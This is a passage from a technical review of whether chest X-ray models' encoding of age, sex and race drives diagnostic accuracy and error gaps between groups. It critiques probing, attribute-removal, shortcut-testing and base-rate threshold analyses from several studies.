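The other check was principal component analysis of the embeddings. In the ordinary disease network, the first component separated sick from healthy patients. Plots of the first four components showed no obvious pattern for sex or race, though younger patients clustered with healthy ones. In the joint network, the first component mainly separated patients by sex, the second by disease, and the third and fourth by race. Glocker and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of shared rather than entangled features.

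Plots like these can miss a lot. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, similar plots showed no clear demographic pattern, even though probes could predict sex very well from the same embeddings. Principal components are also perpendicular by construction, and a classifier can put a large weight on a direction along which the embeddings vary too little for it to appear among the first four components.

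Glocker and colleagues compared whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two groups' cumulative curves. Along the ordinary network's disease direction, they found no detectable difference between Black and White patients (p = 0.42) or between women and men (p = 1.00). But the final scores for pleural effusion did differ between Black and White patients (p = 0.00025) among test patients resampled to balance disease frequency and age. They report finding no strong evidence that the classifier uses race, and warn that their method could miss weak links.

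### Removing the attribute and measuring the loss

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether diagnoses become less accurate. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this approach for language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides it into four checks: the embedding contains the property, removing the property lowers performance, removing the same amount of random information lowers it less, and performance recovers when the property is added back.

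Kim and colleagues brought the idea to chest X-rays on a large scale. They used 230,697 frontal radiographs of 60,518 MIMIC-CXR patients and six frozen encoders, four of them trained without labels. They tested 24 attributes, which were age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records, against ten labels such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart and the presence of tubes or lines. That makes 1,440 combinations. For each one they followed the same steps, called residualisation:

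1. Fit a linear regression, with an L2 penalty, that predicts each number in the embedding from the attribute. For image i and number j, the prediction is x̂_ij = c_j + β_j a_i, where a_i is the patient's value of the attribute.
2. Subtract the prediction, which leaves x̃_ij = x_ij − x̂_ij.
3. Fit a new logistic regression for the finding on the new embeddings, with the same penalty as before.
4. Calculate the dependence, AUROC(X) − AUROC(X̃).

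For a yes-or-no attribute, the subtraction gives both groups nearly the same average embedding. This makes v nearly zero, so w·v is close to zero for every classifier.

| Attribute | Encoding strength | Average link to findings, \|log OR\| | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Age | R² 0.555 | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.011 |
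| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.282 | 0.009 |
| Race (Black versus White) | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | under 0.001 |
| Depression | 0.588 | 0.081 | under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, but removing it reduced the classifier's performance almost the least. Race ranked 14th of 24 attributes by how much the classifier depended on it. Heart failure was harder to predict than sex or race, but removing it reduced performance the most.

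The third column explains much of this. An odds ratio (OR) compares how common a finding is in patients with and without an attribute. If 40% of patients with heart failure have a finding and 20% of other patients do, the odds are 0.67 and 0.25, the odds ratio is 2.7 and its logarithm is 0.98. Kim and colleagues used the size of the logarithm and ignored its sign, so halving the odds counts as much as doubling them. This number explained 50.6% of the variance in dependence across the 1,440 combinations. Among the 22 yes-or-no attributes, adding encoding strength explained only another 0.6 percentage points of the variance.

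The choice of encoder made no detectable difference. The six encoders ranked the attributes almost identically, with correlations between 0.969 and 0.995, although six is too few to rule out small effects.

Hospital diagnoses could make the pattern partly circular, because a doctor may diagnose heart failure after seeing the radiograph. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis without five such conditions, and the slope barely changed (0.027 instead of 0.029). The slope is less reliable for predicting the dependence of a new finding. When they left out one finding at a time and predicted its dependence from the rest, the prediction was more accurate than a simple average for six findings and less accurate for the other four.

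Part of the result follows from how the measure works. An average |log OR| of 0.09 means that a patient's sex alone would predict a finding with an AUROC of about 0.51. No classifier can gain much from such weak information, so removing it can't reduce performance much. Dependence measures how *useful* the attribute was for ranking patients. For a classifier trained and tested in the same hospital, that is a reasonable guide to how much the classifier uses the attribute, but a classifier can also use an attribute without ranking patients any better.

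The odds ratio doesn't fully explain the difference either. Age and race have almost the same average association with the findings, but the classifier depends on age eight times as much as on race. Kim and colleagues suggest that the association with race is concentrated in a few findings and arises mostly through other illnesses. If the classifier can see signs of those illnesses on the radiograph, its performance drops little when information about race is removed.

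### Removal and the gaps between groups

If dependence on an attribute caused the gaps between groups, removing the attribute should narrow them. Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together. The overall AUROC fell by 0.026, but the differences in AUROC between women and men and between age groups barely changed, widening by 0.0003 on average (interval from a widening of 0.0016 to a narrowing of 0.0010). The direction of change varied by finding, with the gap shrinking from 0.018 to 0.006 for pleural effusion and growing from 0.031 to 0.038 for collapsed lung tissue.

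The gap for race is the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among four groups. Removing race left this gap almost unchanged, at 0.070 instead of 0.071. Removing the two heart conditions widened it to 0.079, and removing race as well made no further difference. The encoders with the greatest dependence on race did not have the widest gaps. DINOv2 tied for the highest dependence (0.0018) and had the narrowest gap (0.056), while the DenseNet trained on NIH disease labels had the lowest dependence (0.0011) and a gap of 0.083.

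Kim and colleagues stress that the race gap, which averages 0.069 across nine encoders, is 30 to 75 times as large as the dependence on race. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of four noisy AUROCs, and estimation error makes that difference positive even when the groups don't differ. If all four groups had the same true AUROC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the expected gap would still be 0.06. For the same reason, it means little that the interval around the gap (0.027 to 0.183) excludes zero. Averaged over findings, the four groups' AUROCs were nearly equal, between 0.752 and 0.767, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap is estimation error in the smaller groups.

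Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR and found no statistically significant difference in AUROC by race in any of them. Removing race information may therefore have failed to narrow the AUROC gap mainly because there was little real gap to begin with. The false positive rate at a shared threshold did differ by race in 107 of the models.

### Use that AUROC cannot register

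A classifier can use sex directly without changing the AUROC within each sex. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier in *Counterfactual Marginalisation* by adding a fixed amount to a pleural effusion model's score for every woman before converting it to a probability. All women's scores rise equally, so their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC among women. The model's average loss on CheXpert also barely changed, from 0.444 without the addition to 0.443 with an addition of 1.

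A small shift in one sex's scores changes the overall AUROC very little. Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves and reach an AUROC of 0.856 within each sex. If there are equal numbers of women and men, and the disease is equally common in both, adding a fifth of a standard deviation to every woman's score lowers the overall AUROC by about 0.001. At a cut-off that flags 20% of healthy men, the classifier now flags 26% of healthy women.

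Kim and colleagues found a dependence of about 0.001 for race. Their near-zero results for sex and race rule out a large contribution to ranking, but do not rule out shifts that would matter at a threshold. In their study, false positive rates differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between age groups and between racial groups, while the AUROC gaps, which their removal test tracked, were only 0.05 to 0.07.

### Substitutes and nonlinear traces

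Kim and colleagues fitted a new classifier after each removal, and a new classifier can find substitutes for the removed information. If the original classifier used race as a rough guide to heart disease, its replacement could put more weight on heart size and do just as well without race. The measured dependence on race would then be near zero even though the original classifier used it. The illnesses showed this kind of overlap. The loss from removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together was about 44% smaller than the sum of the losses from removing each separately. Applying the original classifier's weights to the changed embeddings would instead measure how far race had moved the original scores.

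The removal was also only linear. A small neural network could still predict sex from the changed embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, both higher than the linear probes scored on the untouched embeddings. This matters little for a logistic regression, which can only use weighted sums, but a nonlinear classifier could use the remaining information. Other linear methods have the same limit. LEACE, which Askari and Golnari applied to frozen chest X-ray embeddings, guarantees only that no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the data used to fit LEACE.

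To check whether the ranking of attributes depended on linearity, Kim and colleagues repeated the removal for five of them in a much larger set of nonlinear features calculated from the embedding, with random directions as a control. The order did not change. Heart failure and age mattered most, and the effect of sex and race, though no longer zero, was about a fifth that of heart failure.

A study of language models gives a stronger reason to distrust null results. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used a reasoning task in which two known features of a sentence pair fully determine the right answer. When they removed either feature until a linear probe could hardly find it, one model's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points from 79.8%. Removing both features made almost no difference, and even removing the answer itself lowered accuracy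 by only 1.6 points. By the usual logic, these results would mean that the model did not use the only information that could solve the task.

Rozanova and colleagues think the method removed too few of the embedding's many dimensions to have an effect. A strictly linear classifier could not have kept its accuracy after a complete removal of this kind. Their warning therefore applies more to networks with additional layers after the embedding than to Kim and colleagues' logistic regressions.

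### Changing the image instead

Another way to measure a classifier's use of demographic information is to edit the image without changing the classifier. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a generator that redraws a radiograph as if the patient had a different sex or age while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They made 16 versions of each image, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and counted how often the classifier's decision about pleural effusion changed.

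For an ordinary classifier trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, the decision flipped in 14.3% of cases. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained a classifier on data without 95% of the men with effusions and 95% of the healthy women, so that sex strongly predicted effusion. Its flip rate was only slightly higher, at 15.8%. The method detects the added bias, but the high starting rate is difficult to interpret. The ordinary classifier may respond to age and sex, or the generator may alter signs of disease when it changes age and sex. They caution that their measures depend on how realistic the generated images are.

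### One hospital and frozen encoders

The evidence linking odds ratios to dependence comes from a single hospital with many very ill patients, where 60.5% of the radiographs came from portable machines. Kim and colleagues partially checked the result on CheXpert Plus and again found almost no dependence on race alongside a persistent gap. They could not test the illnesses there because MIMIC-CXR is the only public chest X-ray collection with suitable hospital diagnoses. Odds ratios vary with the mix of patients, so an attribute that hardly matters at this Boston hospital could matter in a screening clinic.

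The encoders were also frozen, while many hospitals' systems use fine-tuned ones. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one encoder, RAD-DINO, by training a small number of added weights. The normalised effective rank of its embeddings fell from 0.514 to 0.152. With fewer directions available, disease and demographic signals could move closer together, or the demographic signal could disappear. One experiment isn't enough to determine which happens, and Kim and colleagues leave the question open.

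## Whether stronger demographic encoding goes with larger error gaps

Removing race from frozen embeddings barely affected diagnosis in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, but other researchers have found that networks with more demographic information in their features also make more unequal errors. The usual explanation is that these networks take shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. The shortcut argument has four premises:

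1. A probe can predict a patient's age, sex or race from the embedding.
2. This attribute correlates with the disease label in the training data.
3. The disease classifier exploits the correlation.
4. The classifier's errors therefore differ between groups.

Suppose most training patients with fluid around the lungs are old. A classifier can do well on average by giving a higher score to every chest that looks old, but it will then miss fluid in young patients and wrongly flag it in old ones.

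Probes have shown that sex, age and race can be predicted from the models' features, and simple counts show that these attributes correlate with many findings. It is not yet known whether classifiers use these correlations, or whether doing so makes their errors unequal across groups. If both are true, strengthening the encoding of an attribute while changing nothing else should widen the error gap.

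A classifier that does not use the attribute can also have unequal error rates across groups, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out for diseases that are truly more common in one group. The share of a group that a classifier flags is π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate, where π is the share of the group with the disease. If π differs between two groups but the classifier flags the same share of both, sensitivity and false positive rate can't both be equal across the groups unless the classifier does no better than chance. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) concludes that representations without demographic information are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

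### A correlation across disease-trained networks

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested whether networks trained with disease labels have larger error gaps when they encode demographic information more strongly. Each network was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained to predict one of four MIMIC-CXR labels: "No Finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax (air around a lung) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They trained 3,456 networks, covering every combination of the four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 random choices of settings such as the learning rate, and three random starting points.

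They then froze each network, fitted a linear probe to its features, and compared the probe's AUROC with the gap in missed illness. They measured this gap as the difference in underdiagnosis rates for "No Finding" and the difference in the share of cases missed for the three diseases. They compared adults under 40 with people over 80, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. The gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

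| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap (R) |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These are five of the 16 possible combinations, and they exclude networks with a validation AUROC below 0.7. Each correlation also uses far fewer than 3,456 networks. The published p-values are consistent with samples of roughly 24 to 34, which would match the 36 networks trained by the ordinary method for each label and attribute, minus the excluded ones. Since those 36 come from only 12 choices of settings, there may be even fewer independent comparisons.

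The result links predictable attributes to unequal errors but does not show whether the classifiers use the demographic information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that encoding does not necessarily imply unfairness, because a model may not use the information it encodes. They are less careful in their discussion, where they state that encoding "leads to unfairness".

A common cause could produce the same correlation. The networks differed in learning rate and in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Some settings may make a network retain more information from the image, including age, and separately widen the gap between the scores of young and old patients. Signs of chronic illness could have a similar effect. If a network detects them well, age can be predicted better from its features and older patients will get higher scores, even if the network doesn't use age itself.

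### Choosing a network for another hospital

Yang and colleagues also tested the Boston-trained networks on five outside collections, from Stanford, Bethesda (two), Spain and Vietnam. Networks that detected disease well in Boston usually did so elsewhere, but those with small gaps in Boston did not always have small gaps elsewhere. For effusion and age, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax and sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 pairings of finding and demographic attribute, and weak in three more.

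This creates a problem for a developer who has data from only one hospital and must pick a network to use at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues kept the networks whose AUROC was close to the best and tested eight rules that use only Boston data to choose among them. They judged each rule by how far the chosen network's gap at the new site exceeded the smallest gap of any candidate there, averaged over 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute. Picking the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at the new sites than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

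The shortcut argument explains this well. The correlation between age and disease differs between hospitals, so a network that relies on it will make different errors in each. A small gap in Boston may also be due to chance, or to two biases that cancel out there.

One of the six training methods, DANN, removes demographic information adversarially: a second classifier is trained to predict the attribute from the encoder's features, while the encoder is trained to make that classifier fail. With ordinary networks, the rate of missed cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. DANN and GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the worst results, both closed this gap in Boston with a similar AUROC. DANN also had the smallest average gap at the other hospitals.

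This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation, because DANN is designed to reduce the encoding. It still isn't conclusive, since making age unpredictable also removes signs of disease that vary with age. Among networks for "No Finding", those with smaller error gaps between age groups also had larger calibration gaps (R = −0.85), meaning that the accuracy of their scores as estimates of risk differed more between young and old patients.

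The p-values for these comparisons, about 10⁻⁹³ for the selection rule and 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ordinary training, are not usable as evidence. A rank test on 42 combinations can't produce values that small. The test evidently compared 1,000 resampled averages per method, so more resampling would shrink the p-values without any new data.

### Changing the amount of age information

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested more directly whether classifiers exploit an attribute. They gave a disease network a second output that predicts age, and multiplied that output's effect on the shared layers by a chosen number. Positive numbers make the features carry more age information, and negative numbers make them carry less. They trained 125 networks per experiment, using 25 numbers and five starting points for each.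 If a classifier uses age as a shortcut, its unfairness should rise as the number increases.

In the NIH collection, a linear probe on the ordinary network for pleural effusion predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age reached 6.4 years, so the ordinary network encoded age rather weakly.

The measure of unfairness was the average of two slopes, which show how steeply the chance of a positive result changes with age in patients with the condition and in patients without it. For the ordinary chest X-ray networks, this average was 0.01 to 0.02, which corresponds to a change in performance of 11 to 22% per decade of age.

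They also trained on two altered versions of the NIH data. In the original training data, patients with an effusion were on average three years older than those without. Dropping selected patients raised this difference to 11 years in a biased version and roughly removed it in a balanced one. A positive correlation in this table means that networks with stronger demographic encoding were less fair.

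| Condition | Attribute | Training data | Correlation (Spearman) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion | Age | Biased | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion | Age | Balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly | Race | CheXpert | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | Skin images | 0.18 | 0.075 |

For effusion, the effect of the dose depended on how strongly age correlated with the label, as the shortcut argument predicts. Results were similar for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and for a general "abnormal" label. For cardiomegaly, some networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so good diagnosis there did not require the race information.

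The same experiment shows that a probe score alone is a poor measure of fairness. Brown and colleagues compared networks that predicted age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by 47% per decade of age in the networks trained on the biased data and by only 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data.

Acne was the intended counterexample. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the ordinary network encoded age strongly, and it missed far more acne in older patients. Yet changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is not the main cause here and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older skin or less reliable labels. The evidence for a contrast is thin, though. The correlation of 0.18 for acne is statistically indistinguishable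 from the 0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Their test is also meant to detect a shortcut, not to measure the size of its effect, so it can't show that the effect was small for acne.

### Google's CXR Foundation model

The networks in both studies learned their features from disease labels, alone or with demographic labels. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* has a setup closer to using a ready-made encoder. Ben Glocker's team compared Google's CXR Foundation, whose weights they could not change, with a DenseNet-121 trained in full on CheXpert. They trained three classifiers on Google's embeddings, one linear and two with hidden layers.

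The principal components of Google's encoder differed more by sex and race than those of the DenseNet. Along the first three components, which also separated sick from healthy patients, 10 of the 12 comparisons by sex or race were statistically significant for Google's encoder and 4 were for the DenseNet.

The performance gaps were larger too. The team measured performance as sensitivity minus the false positive rate, on test sets resampled to balance race, age and disease frequency. With Google's encoder, performance on "No Finding" was about 7% lower for women than the average across groups, and performance on pleural effusion was about 11% lower for Black patients.

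This fits the idea that stronger encoding brings larger gaps, but the two models differ in too many other ways to show that encoding is the cause. Google's encoder was consistently worse at detecting disease, and much worse for cardiomegaly, so its unequal errors may be part of its weaker performance overall. More than 700,000 of its 800,000 training radiographs came from India, while the DenseNet was trained on images from the hospital that supplied the test set. The DenseNet was also the only one with all its layers trained for the task.

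Google's encoder is not self-supervised either. It was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which gives images with the same label (normal or abnormal) similar vectors and pushes the two classes apart. Glocker's team expected self-supervised encoders to show similar biases, because self-supervised training tends to group people who look alike, but they had no such encoders to test.

### Labels that are wrong for one group

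Biased labels could produce both strong encoding and unequal errors. If doctors miss an illness more often in one group, a network that learns their labels well will miss it more often in that group too. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this by relabelling 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, for 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. The datasets covered X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, and the networks were scored on unaltered labels.

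The damage depended on how easily a network could recognise the mislabelled group. For example, an image might have a correct disease probability of 60%, with a cut-off of 50%. A network that recognises the mislabelled group learns a probability of 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, for its members and misses the case. A network that can't distinguish between two equally large groups learns the average of 45% and 60%, or 52.5%, and flags patients from both.

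The experiments matched this reasoning. When networks could identify the group with an AUROC below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled group, and the other group was mostly unharmed. The AUROC was above 0.9 for all the chest X-ray attributes.

Jones and colleagues then froze the networks and fitted probes. Networks trained on the altered labels encoded an attribute more strongly the more visible it was in the images, but those trained on the original labels showed no significant association. Fitting biased labels can therefore increase both the encoding and the error gap. This could explain part of the correlation in Yang and colleagues' study, if some of their networks fitted the biases in the Boston labels more closely than others. The remedy would then be better labels, although the demographic information would still matter,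 because a network has to recognise a group to reproduce errors specific to it.

In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues tested better labels on 243,331 MIMIC-CXR radiographs. They trained "No Finding" classifiers once with labels from the usual rule-based program and once with labels that a large language model had extracted from the reports. They measured error gaps as differences in underdiagnosis rates between Black and White patients.

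| Model | Gap, rule-based labels | Gap, language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional disease-trained network | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| Classifier on RAD-DINO | 0.085 | 0.068 |
| Classifier on Google's CXR Foundation | 0.066 | 0.054 |

With the new labels, age gaps shrank by 35 to 46% and the small sex gaps by about a quarter. The images and model types stayed the same, so a sizeable part of these gaps seems to come from the labels. Khosravi and colleagues don't say whether the new labels were also used to score the test images. If they were, some of the improvement could come from more accurate scoring rather than fairer models. Most of the race gap remained. The new labels also came from the same doctors' reports, so they can't correct for illness the doctors missed.

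In this comparison, the race gap was no larger with Google's encoder than with the conventional network, which also conflicts with the earlier findings of Glocker's team. The two studies used different hospitals and performance measures, so the larger gaps that Glocker's team found may not be a general property of the encoder.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that uncertainty in the CheXpert labels did not fall disproportionately on any group, and concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of bias. But uncertainty is a poor test for label noise, because a doctor who overlooks an illness won't express doubt about it in the report.

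### Frozen self-supervised encoders

If a demographic attribute such as age helps a network predict disease labels, training on those labels strengthens the network's signal for it, so the networks that use the attribute most may also encode it most strongly. A frozen self-supervised encoder does not change when a classifier is trained on its output, so its demographic signal is equally strong whether or not the classifier uses it. The correlations that Yang and colleagues found therefore need not hold for these encoders.

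The few direct comparisons show no consistent pattern. Askari and Golnari trained small neural networks on frozen CheXpert embeddings and measured underdiagnosis gaps relative to the largest group:

| | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of age (AUROC) | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Gap for patients under 40 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| Encoding of race (AUROC) | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gap for Black patients | 0.095 | 0.106 |
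| Encoding of sex (AUROC) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gap between women and men | near zero | near zero |

Of the two encoders, RAD-DINO encodes age more strongly but has the smaller age gap, and the attribute that both encode best has almost no gap. Two encoders are too few to establish a trend, and RAD-DINO also detects disease better, which may narrow its gaps. Age information may still contribute to the age gap within a single encoder, because linear erasure reduced the age gaps in the same experiment.

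*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro, 2026) used a single encoder, RAD-DINO, and varied how classifiers used its features, which avoided differences between encoders. A classifier that combined image patches from several layers was the most accurate and encoded race most strongly, but its error gaps were not consistently smaller or larger. The early layers encoded race most weakly, and classifiers using them had the largest gaps. Poor disease detection may explain this, because early layers mostly capture simple visual patterns.

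Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, found results closer to what the shortcut argument predicts. They fine-tuned self-supervised encoders on CheXpert. Encoders pretrained on medical images detected disease better than those pretrained on everyday photographs, but had larger AUROC gaps by sex and race. However, adding CheXpert images to the NIH pretraining images reduced the sex gap from 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points and the race gap from 3.1 to 2.8. Khan and colleagues did not measure demographic encoding, and fine-tuning changes it, so their results are weak evidence about frozen encoders.

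In the largest comparison of frozen encoders, Lotfinia and colleagues measured the gap in false positive rate between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates within each hospital. The median gap was 0.092 for public encoders, 0.096 for encoders they trained on racially balanced images, and 0.093 for an encoder with random weights. Removing words for race, sex and age from the training reports, or adding a sentence that named them, made no significant difference.

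When Lotfinia and colleagues compared their own encoders across all hospitals, those trained to match images to reports usually had a smaller race gap in false positives than those trained with self-supervised contrastive learning or disease labels. They did not probe these encoders for race, so it is unclear whether weaker encoding of race explains the smaller gap.

The random encoder is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that stronger encoding goes with larger gaps. In the earlier experiments by Glocker's team, probes on untrained networks predicted race with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68, well below those on trained encoders. If Lotfinia and colleagues' random encoder was similar, it had the same race gap with a much weaker race signal. Even a weak signal can produce a gap if one group's scores are slightly higher overall and all groups share one cut-off.

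## How encoded demographics can shift error rates at a shared threshold

A classifier can give one group lower scores because it has correctly learned that a disease is rarer in that group. This is the most specific explanation for how demographic information in an embedding could cause unequal errors. It predicts the direction and maximum size of the effect, so we can compare it with measured error rates.

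### Base rates and scores

For a patient in group a with embedding x, Bayes' rule splits the log odds of disease into two parts:

log odds(disease | x, a) = log [p(x | disease, a) / p(x | no disease, a)] + log [π_a / (1 − π_a)]

The first part is the evidence in the image. The second part, the prior log odds, depends only on π_a, the share of the group's patients with the disease. The training loss is lowest when a classifier's outputs match the true probabilities. A classifier that can extract group membership from the embedding therefore has the lowest loss when it lowers the scores of the group with less disease, by up to the difference between the two groups' prior log odds.

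In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of the radiographs of White patients and 16% of those of Black patients show a pleural effusion. The prior log odds are log(0.27/0.73) = −0.995 and log(0.16/0.84) = −1.658, a difference of 0.66.

Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 both in patients with an effusion and in patients without one, and that those with an effusion score 1.5 points higher on average. The AUROC is then Φ(1.5/√2), or 0.86. Each extra point of score raises the log odds of an effusion by 1.5, so a difference of 0.66 in log odds equals 0.44 points. If the classifier lowers every Black patient's score by 0.44, the order among Black patients stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.86 in both groups.

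If one threshold for all patients is set to find 80% of the effusions in White patients, it falls at an estimated effusion probability of 24%. A Black patient whose radiograph shows signs as strong as those of a White patient at this threshold gets an estimate of 14%, so the classifier doesn't flag the image.

| | White patients | Black patients, scores lowered | Black patients, scores not lowered |
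|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 14% | 26% |
| Missed effusions per 1,000 patients | 54 | 55 | 32 |
| False alarms per 1,000 patients | 186 | 114 | 214 |
| Share of flagged patients who have an effusion | 54% | 48% | 37% |

Lowering the scores adds 23 missed effusions per 1,000 Black patients and removes 100 false alarms. A threshold of 24% makes sense if a missed effusion is about three times as harmful as a false alarm. By that standard, lowering the scores reduces total harm, which is why training rewards it. But the classifier now misses 34% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 20% in White patients.

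The lowered scores are also only as accurate as the base rates. If doctors in Boston overlooked effusions in Black patients, the true rate would be above 16%, and the classifier would lower these patients' scores too much.

### When the embedding reveals race only partly

The full shift of 0.66 requires an embedding that reveals race with certainty. With a less certain signal, the best a classifier can do is blend the two base rates as 0.16q + 0.27(1 − q), where q is the probability, given the embedding, that the patient is Black. The next table shows the average result for Black patients if they make up 19% of the total and the race signal is independent of the signs of disease. At the shared threshold, the classifier still detects 80% of White patients' effusions.

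| AUROC for race | Shift in log odds | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.04 | 79% | 25% |
| 0.84 | 0.17 | 77% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 0.49 | 70% | 16% |
| 1.00 | 0.66 | 66% | 14% |

The frozen encoders that Kim and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 0.83 for race, so this mechanism could produce only about a quarter of the maximum shift. The shift approaches its maximum only at AUROCs like 0.98, which networks reach when trained on race directly.

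Glocker and colleagues reported that, at a shared threshold, their MIMIC-CXR network detected 84% of effusions in White patients and 79% in Black patients, with false positive rates of 22% and 15%. Both rates were lower for Black patients, as predicted, while the AUROCs were close, at 0.89 and 0.91. If we again assume that the scores follow bell curves, Black patients' scores were about 0.2 standard deviations lower than White patients' scores.

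That is more than the race signal can account for. A probe on this network's embeddings predicted race with an AUROC of 0.81, which could explain a shift of at most 0.1 standard deviations. The estimate is rough, because race signals and signs of disease are unlikely to be fully independent, but it suggests that something else also lowered the scores.

For the label "No Finding", the mechanism predicts the opposite shift, because 38% of Black patients' images have this label but only 29% of White patients' images do. The network should therefore give Black patients higher "No Finding" scores and miss more of their illness. It did wrongly label 25% of Black patients' abnormal images as healthy, compared with 19% for White patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found the same pattern of underdiagnosis.

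Differences of the same kind were much larger in a chest X-ray model for airflow obstruction, a narrowing of the airways. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* reports that sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower in Asian than in White patients, while specificity (the share of patients without the condition who are correctly classified as negative) was 14 points higher. Obstruction was less common among the Asian patients.

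### Equal ranking and unequal errors in 117 models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether racial groups generally differ in error rates but not in ranking. They fitted logistic regressions to the frozen features of nine public encoders for 13 chest X-ray findings, which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the positive images in the validation data. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest values among racial groups.

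| | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUROC difference (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant race difference in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positive rate (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

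In the median model, the gap in false-positive rates between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

Separating the hospitals was important because the racial groups come from the two hospitals in very different proportions, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, the race difference in AUROC was significant in 40 models.

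If one group's scores are lower overall, that group should have fewer false alarms and more missed findings. In Boston, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. The difference between groups was large among patients under 40. In White patients, the median model detected 70% of findings and raised false alarms on 28% of the other images, compared with 50% and 13% in Hispanic or Latino patients.

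Changing the encoder did not help. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models on 22 encoders that they had pretrained themselves and on one with random weights. Again no model had a significant race difference in AUROC in either hospital, while the false positive rate differed significantly in 259 models in Boston and 140 at Stanford. Averaged over the two hospitals, the difference in false positive rate was significant in

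- 75 of the 78 models whose encoders were pretrained on equal numbers of images from each racial category,
- 25 of the 26 whose encoders learned from reports without words for race, sex or age,
- all 13 built on the random encoder.

The first two results are less surprising given how the classifiers were fitted. A classifier learns base rates from the data used to fit it, and the logistic regressions were all fitted to the ordinary, unbalanced images. Balancing an encoder's training images does not change how often each racial group has a finding in those data.

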